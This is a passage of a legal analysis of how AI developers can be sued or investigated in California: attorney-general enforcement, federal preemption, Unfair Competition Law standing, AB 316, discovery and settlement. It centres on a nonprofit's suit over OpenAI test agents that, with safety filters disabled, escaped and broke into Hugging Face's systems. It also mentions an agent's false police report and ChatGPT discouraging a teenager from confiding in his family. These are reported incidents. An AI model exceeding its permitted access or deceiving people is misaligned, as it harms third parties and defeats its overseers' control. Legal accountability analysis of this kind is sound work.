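All of these enforcers can decide not to act. An attorney general has a limited staff and thousands of possible cases, and courts very rarely order one to sue. Bonta has been hiring specialists for an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. With their help, he should depend less on developers to explain their own evidence, but the Midas Project and the biologist still have no greater right to a decision.

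Elections give attorneys general a reason to take on unpopular companies. All fifteen who signed the August letter are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so attorneys general in both parties have concerns about OpenAI. But four of the fifteen were running for governor or the US Senate in 2026, and a case that attracts voters in an election year may seem less urgent afterwards. A technical failure with no sympathetic victim may never get their attention.

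The FTC is more exposed to pressure from the White House. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, citing the administration's AI policy. The FTC's chairman now helps lead Trump's task force on AI, which works with the companies the FTC is investigating. He could use the investigation to make the companies keep their White House promises, or drop it to help them compete with China.

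### The threat of federal override

Congress could take away some of the states' powers. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta opposed the ban in several letters, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but a federal lawsuit could delay enforcement and make a state more cautious.

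Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national standard, since fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow and might conflict. SB 53 already partly addresses this by letting a developer meet its incident-reporting duties through a federal standard that California has recognised as at least equally strict. Bonta objects to giving Congress exclusive authority because it has repeatedly failed to pass laws on data protection and AI.

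The leading federal proposals, including Anthropic's draft bill, would override state laws written for frontier AI. They would threaten SB 53 more than they would threaten California's claims against OpenAI, which rest on laws that apply to every business. Bonta could still sue a developer for misleading the public about its safety testing. But if SB 53 were overridden and Congress did not replace its publication duties, a developer could avoid much of the risk of such a lawsuit by saying less about its tests.

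## Private lawsuits and the problem of standing

An attorney general may decide not to sue, and people who wanted a lawsuit can do little about it. A private plaintiff can sue without an official's permission but must have standing, a personal stake in the dispute that the law recognises. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court dismisses the case before deciding whether the developer did anything wrong.

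Standing is a serious obstacle to suing over the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face has an obvious stake but has not sued. LASST, the non-profit that did sue, was not hacked and bases its case on lost staff time.

### What a plaintiff must have lost

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's lawsuit also uses. Under that law, a business practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so a plaintiff can sometimes use it to enforce a statute that gives private people no right to sue. Someone might try this with SB 53, which has no private right of action, though a developer would reply that the legislature gave only the attorney general the power to seek its penalties.

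Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Businesses complained that lawyers were suing small firms without an injured client, and voters approved Proposition 64 to stop these suits. Private plaintiffs must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging.

The leading case on how organisations can meet this test is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023), a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court. The court confirmed that only economic losses count, but that even a very small one is enough. Someone who paid for a subscription because of a false safety claim could therefore qualify, while someone whose only harm was anxiety about superintelligence could not.

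Private plaintiffs who win can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages or civil penalties. Because they can ask for an injunction that mainly benefits the public, a plaintiff who lost very little can seek an order with very large effects. This is why the two sides fight so hard over standing.

### Suing over someone else's break-in

LASST sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin reports that CNBC called the suit apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

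The main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for compensation and an injunction. LASST did not own any of the computers, so it has to sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead.

The anti-hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission or causes such access. OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company says it made the connection only on 20 July. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* identifies a similar difficulty with the federal anti-hacking law, which requires intent.

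LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies partly on how OpenAI ran the test. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, and it resumed testing on 7 July, two days after taking offline the server that the agents had misused. This is good evidence that staff knew the agents were misbehaving, but weaker evidence that they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the agents would break into another company.

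LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. It points out that OpenAI had joined other technology leaders in urging organisations to prioritise cyber defence. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, so this claim might survive even if LASST can't prove what OpenAI's staff knew. But California's courts have not settled on a single test of unfairness.

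OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the break-in was a serious incident and that the company had responded to it, but he called the lawsuit "completely without merit" without explaining why. Lack of standing is an obvious first argument for OpenAI's lawyers.

### Whether staff time counts as lost money

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff put other projects aside and spent dozens of hours on briefings about the incident for regulators, civil society groups and the public. LASST had given three such briefings.

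The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the Aetna case. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors from its network for referring too many patients outside it. The California Medical Association thought this interfered with doctors' judgement and spent staff time opposing the policy. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing, since its salaried employees would have been paid anyway. The court held instead that when an organisation moves its staff to a new problem, it loses the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

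The association still needed a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and Aetna's policy had to threaten that mission. It also had to have spent the time on something other than suing Aetna or preparing to sue.

| | California Medical Association | LASST |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Representing doctors and protecting public health, since 1856 | Legal advocacy for safe science and technology |
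| Staff time diverted | 200–250 hours, by its own estimate | "Dozens of hours" |
| What staff did | Investigated the policy, wrote a guide for doctors, dealt with Aetna on their behalf and wrote to two regulators | Briefed regulators, civil society and the public |
| Time before suing | About two years | Ten weeks after OpenAI's first public statement |

The smaller number of hours should not matter much, because the court does not require a large loss. LASST also does not need members who were hacked. The court approved of an earlier ruling that the Animal Legal Defense Fund had standing because it had diverted its own staff to investigate a restaurant serving foie gras despite a state ban and to try to get the local authorities to act. The restaurant had done nothing to the group directly.

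LASST's purpose may cause it more trouble. Aetna had warned that anyone could set up a group with a vague name, do a little advocacy and sue anyone they liked. The court answered that such a group would struggle to show a mission that made sense apart from its lawsuits. OpenAI can argue that an organisation of legal advocates exists largely to bring lawsuits. LASST can reply that it also informs regulators and the public, and that it was founded to deal with events like a break-in by hundreds of AI agents.

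The ten weeks are also a weakness. In another case the court discussed, a bail agency claimed standing based on what it had spent investigating a competitor it later sued. The claim failed because the agency had spent the money gathering evidence for the lawsuit. OpenAI will want to know when LASST decided to sue and whether the briefings drew on the same work as the complaint. If a lawyer spent August drafting the complaint and then presented the research to a few officials, those hours would not help LASST. It would have a good argument if staff had already put aside other projects to answer regulators' questions.

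LASST has a reasonable chance of getting past an early motion to dismiss, when the judge normally has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, but it would have to prove them later. When Aetna's lawyers questioned the medical association's employees about its records, one said the association was still trying to work out what its response had cost. The Supreme Court nevertheless accepted a later estimate from the association's general counsel as enough to send the case back for trial, without deciding that the association had proved its loss.

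LASST would probably do worse in a federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors and medical groups to the rules on an abortion pill. It held that an organisation cannot create standing merely by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. The California court's 2023 decision relied on older federal decisions that the 2024 ruling read more narrowly. OpenAI could eventually ask the California court to reconsider, but a trial judge in San Francisco must follow the 2023 decision.

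The Aetna ruling does little to help individuals such as the biologist worried about a Claude model. It concerned an organisation's paid staff time, and the court expressly declined to decide whether a person could rely on their own unpaid hours to establish standing.

### The plaintiff that stayed away

Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Wired that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. He thought there were "structural reasons" for this. The two companies do business together, and a lawsuit would be expensive and would raise questions about Hugging Face's own security.

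Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly called on OpenAI to release the agents' traces (the records of what they did) and provide computing power for building defences. The Next Web reported in *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* that OpenAI had not publicly committed to either, and saw little obvious incentive for OpenAI to agree.

As the owner of the hacked computers, Hugging Face could bring the anti-hacking claim directly. It could show harm from having to replace credentials and rebuild part of its systems, without relying on an argument about diverted staff. It could seek compensation as well as an injunction, and could demand the traces as evidence. It would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, but it could add a negligence claim, which does not require that proof.

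Hugging Face could also still change its mind and sue, since California's anti-hacking law generally allows three years to do so. That possibility gives Delangue some bargaining power until the summer of 2029. LASST cannot make Hugging Face join its case, although either side could subpoena relevant documents from the company.

### "The AI did it" is no defence

A Californian law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies when someone sues a company and alleges that an AI system it developed, modified or used harmed them. The company may not defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law is meant to rule out an argument OpenAI might make, that its agents, rather than the company, broke into Hugging Face.

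Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove each part of the claim, and the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another person was partly to blame. In LASST's case, the law stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly". A jury hearing a negligence claim could also find that OpenAI took reasonable care and the agents escaped anyway.

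AB 316 also fits LASST's case imperfectly, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's loss is the hours it spent responding. OpenAI could argue that the law therefore does not apply, although a judge might well find that reading too narrow for a law meant to keep companies responsible for their AI.

AB 316 may not change much in practice. Even before the lawsuit, data protection lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thought the company operating an agent would probably be liable for an attack, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. He said excuses like "AI did it" did not exist in law. But a clear statute saves plaintiffs from arguing the point in every case, and that could matter more as agents work for longer without supervision.

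### What the court could order

LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It also wants the court to forbid unlawful and unfair business practices. Whitmer hopes such an order would push OpenAI and other developers to change how they build and test their models.

The order might do less than he hopes. The law already forbids OpenAI to hack people, and judges are often reluctant to issue an injunction that mainly repeats the law. Because the order says "knowingly", OpenAI could also argue that it had not disobeyed if agents escaped again without anyone at the company realising. An order to keep test environments disconnected from the internet, or to stop a test when agents misuse a server, would be easier to enforce. A judge could draft a more specific order after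 hearing the evidence.

A plaintiff called Jane Doe asked for much more precise orders in another case against OpenAI. Her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), concerned one ChatGPT user she considered dangerous. She wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, make sure he had not opened new accounts, and tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again. She also wanted it to warn the police and any other potential victims identified in his chat logs. OpenAI could object that some of these measures would invade the user's privacy, but it would know exactly what it had to do.

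Like California, LASST must also show that another break-in is likely. It cites other incidents, including an attack on RubyGems in May and the intrusions into Australian government websites.

LASST is also asking for its legal fees. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them, but another California law lets courts award fees to a party that enforces an important public right. LASST is a small non-profit suing one of the world's richest start-ups, so whether it can afford to continue may depend on recovering its fees.

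### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November four other non-profits asked the same court to go much further and freeze development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Whitmer among their lawyers, alongside Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

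The complaint opens with the Hugging Face incident, then describes others, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It alleges that five practices are unlawful, among them developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. It also quotes the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. No defendant had responded by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

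These four groups have the same problem with standing as LASST, but it is harder for them to solve. LASST can point to one event and the work it did in response. The four groups object to a whole field of research. Much of its harm lies in the future, and a risk that everyone shares is not a financial loss. If they rely on diverted staff time, they will have to connect it to the practices they want to stop, and probably also to each company, because Meta did not cause them to spend hours responding to OpenAI's agents.

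Public Citizen has one advantage over LASST. It was campaigning for consumers decades before ChatGPT existed, so nobody can plausibly accuse it of inventing a mission for this lawsuit. But the broader an organisation's mission, the easier it is for a defendant to say that the staff were doing their normal work. The Aetna ruling helps here too, because the court found that the medical association might have suffered a loss even though it was doing the kind of work it had always done.

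The remedy may be an even bigger obstacle. No California statute bans building superintelligence, so the groups must show that developing it breaks some other rule or is unfair. The companies will say that the legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose to require safety frameworks and reports instead of a ban. The plaintiffs can answer that these disclosure requirements don't give companies permission to create the danger.

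The executives' warnings are powerful evidence that the companies foresaw serious harm, but they do not establish what a judge should prohibit. An order would have to specify which models were too advanced, whether the companies could keep improving existing ones, and what would have to happen before work could resume. It would affect researchers outside California and leave competitors abroad free to continue. California's courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law to complex policy questions that they think belong to legislators or regulators, and this looks like a strong candidate.

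In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to order a similar halt to OpenAI's development until the company had independent oversight. A state official does not have to show lost money, but would face many of the same questions about the order.

### When the injury is plain

Matthew and Maria Raine have no such trouble with standing. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. MLex's page on the case lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. California lets parents in their position sue over a child's death, and their stake in the case is clear.

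The parties in Raine v. OpenAI instead dispute whether the company is responsible. The parents must first show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty and failed to meet it. For some of their claims, they also need the court to treat ChatGPT as a product, like a car with faulty brakes, rather than as a service or a form of speech.

They then have to prove causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold someone liable for another person's suicide, though there are exceptions. OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken the company's terms, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed suicide methods with him. AB 316 does not settle this, because OpenAI blames Adam's use of ChatGPT and his earlier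 difficulties rather than its model's autonomy.

If the parents win, the jury must put a value on their loss. Wrongful death damages in California cover losses such as companionship and support, but not the parents' grief. Punitive damages would require proof of conduct much worse than carelessness.

The case still appears to be before the trial court, without a verdict. Much of what it has revealed came from conversations the parents found on Adam's phone, which their complaint quotes at length, rather than from OpenAI's internal files. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. The parents later added a claim, based partly on guidelines the company had published, that OpenAI had weakened its rules on such conversations before his death. OpenAI disputes these allegations,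 but they gave other families and the public a much clearer idea of what can happen in a long conversation with a chatbot.

Other families then sued OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven cases, filed on one day in November 2025, which allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes much the same legal claims as the Raines' complaint, over another death. Plaintiffs can rarely prove an allegation about internal warnings from what is on a phone, so they need the company's own documents.

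### How discovery makes a company answer

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. In California a plaintiff can demand documents and send written questions, which the company normally has 30 days to answer. A plaintiff who does not know whom to question under oath can name a subject and require the company to send the people who know most about it.

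LASST could use this to ask who decided to resume testing on 7 July, what they had read beforehand and whether anyone objected. METR could not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, because its agreement with the company did not cover that question. In a lawsuit, a company can object to particular questions, but a judge decides whether the objection is valid.

Other lawsuits have already forced OpenAI to hand over a good deal of evidence. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to The New York Times and other publishers suing over copyright. OpenAI had objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to directors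 before they dismissed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and this kind of detail about the dismissal took two years to become public.

Unlike Musk, most plaintiffs cannot afford a long lawsuit. Discovery also lets defendants demand information from plaintiffs. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial, a request their lawyers called harassment. LASST can expect demands for timesheets and internal emails about why it held its briefings. A company is entitled to test the case against it, but these demands can discourage people from suing.

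Standing matters so much partly because of discovery. In California a plaintiff can begin requesting evidence before the judge rules on a motion to dismiss, though the judge can pause discovery. If LASST loses on standing, the case ends and it can no longer request evidence.

### Secrecy and settlement

Much of what a plaintiff learns never reaches the public. The two sides usually agree on a protective order, which limits who can see confidential material. In a case against an AI developer, the order may cover source code, security weaknesses and users' conversations, often for good reason. A California judge needs a strong justification to seal documents that the parties rely on in court, but most documents exchanged in discovery are never filed there. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court Adam's full transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it made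 public. Sealing them protects the dead teenager's privacy, but outsiders cannot check whether either side is quoting him fairly.

A settlement can end a lawsuit before a court decides whether the defendant is liable. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The following January the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families may have received compensation and been spared a painful trial. But other parents got no ruling on whether the companies were liable, and they can't use any evidence that stayed confidential.

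Arbitration clauses can keep a user's claim out of open court. They probably would not stop LASST or Hugging Face from suing over the break-in, unless OpenAI could show that a contract with the plaintiff covered the break-in.

LASST is not seeking damages, so OpenAI cannot end the case by paying for a few dozen hours of staff time. It could offer to adopt new rules for its cyber tests if LASST drops the suit. Making that agreement a court order would let LASST go back to the judge if OpenAI broke it. A private agreement would be harder to enforce, and the public might never see what OpenAI's staff had said under oath about the decision to resume testing.
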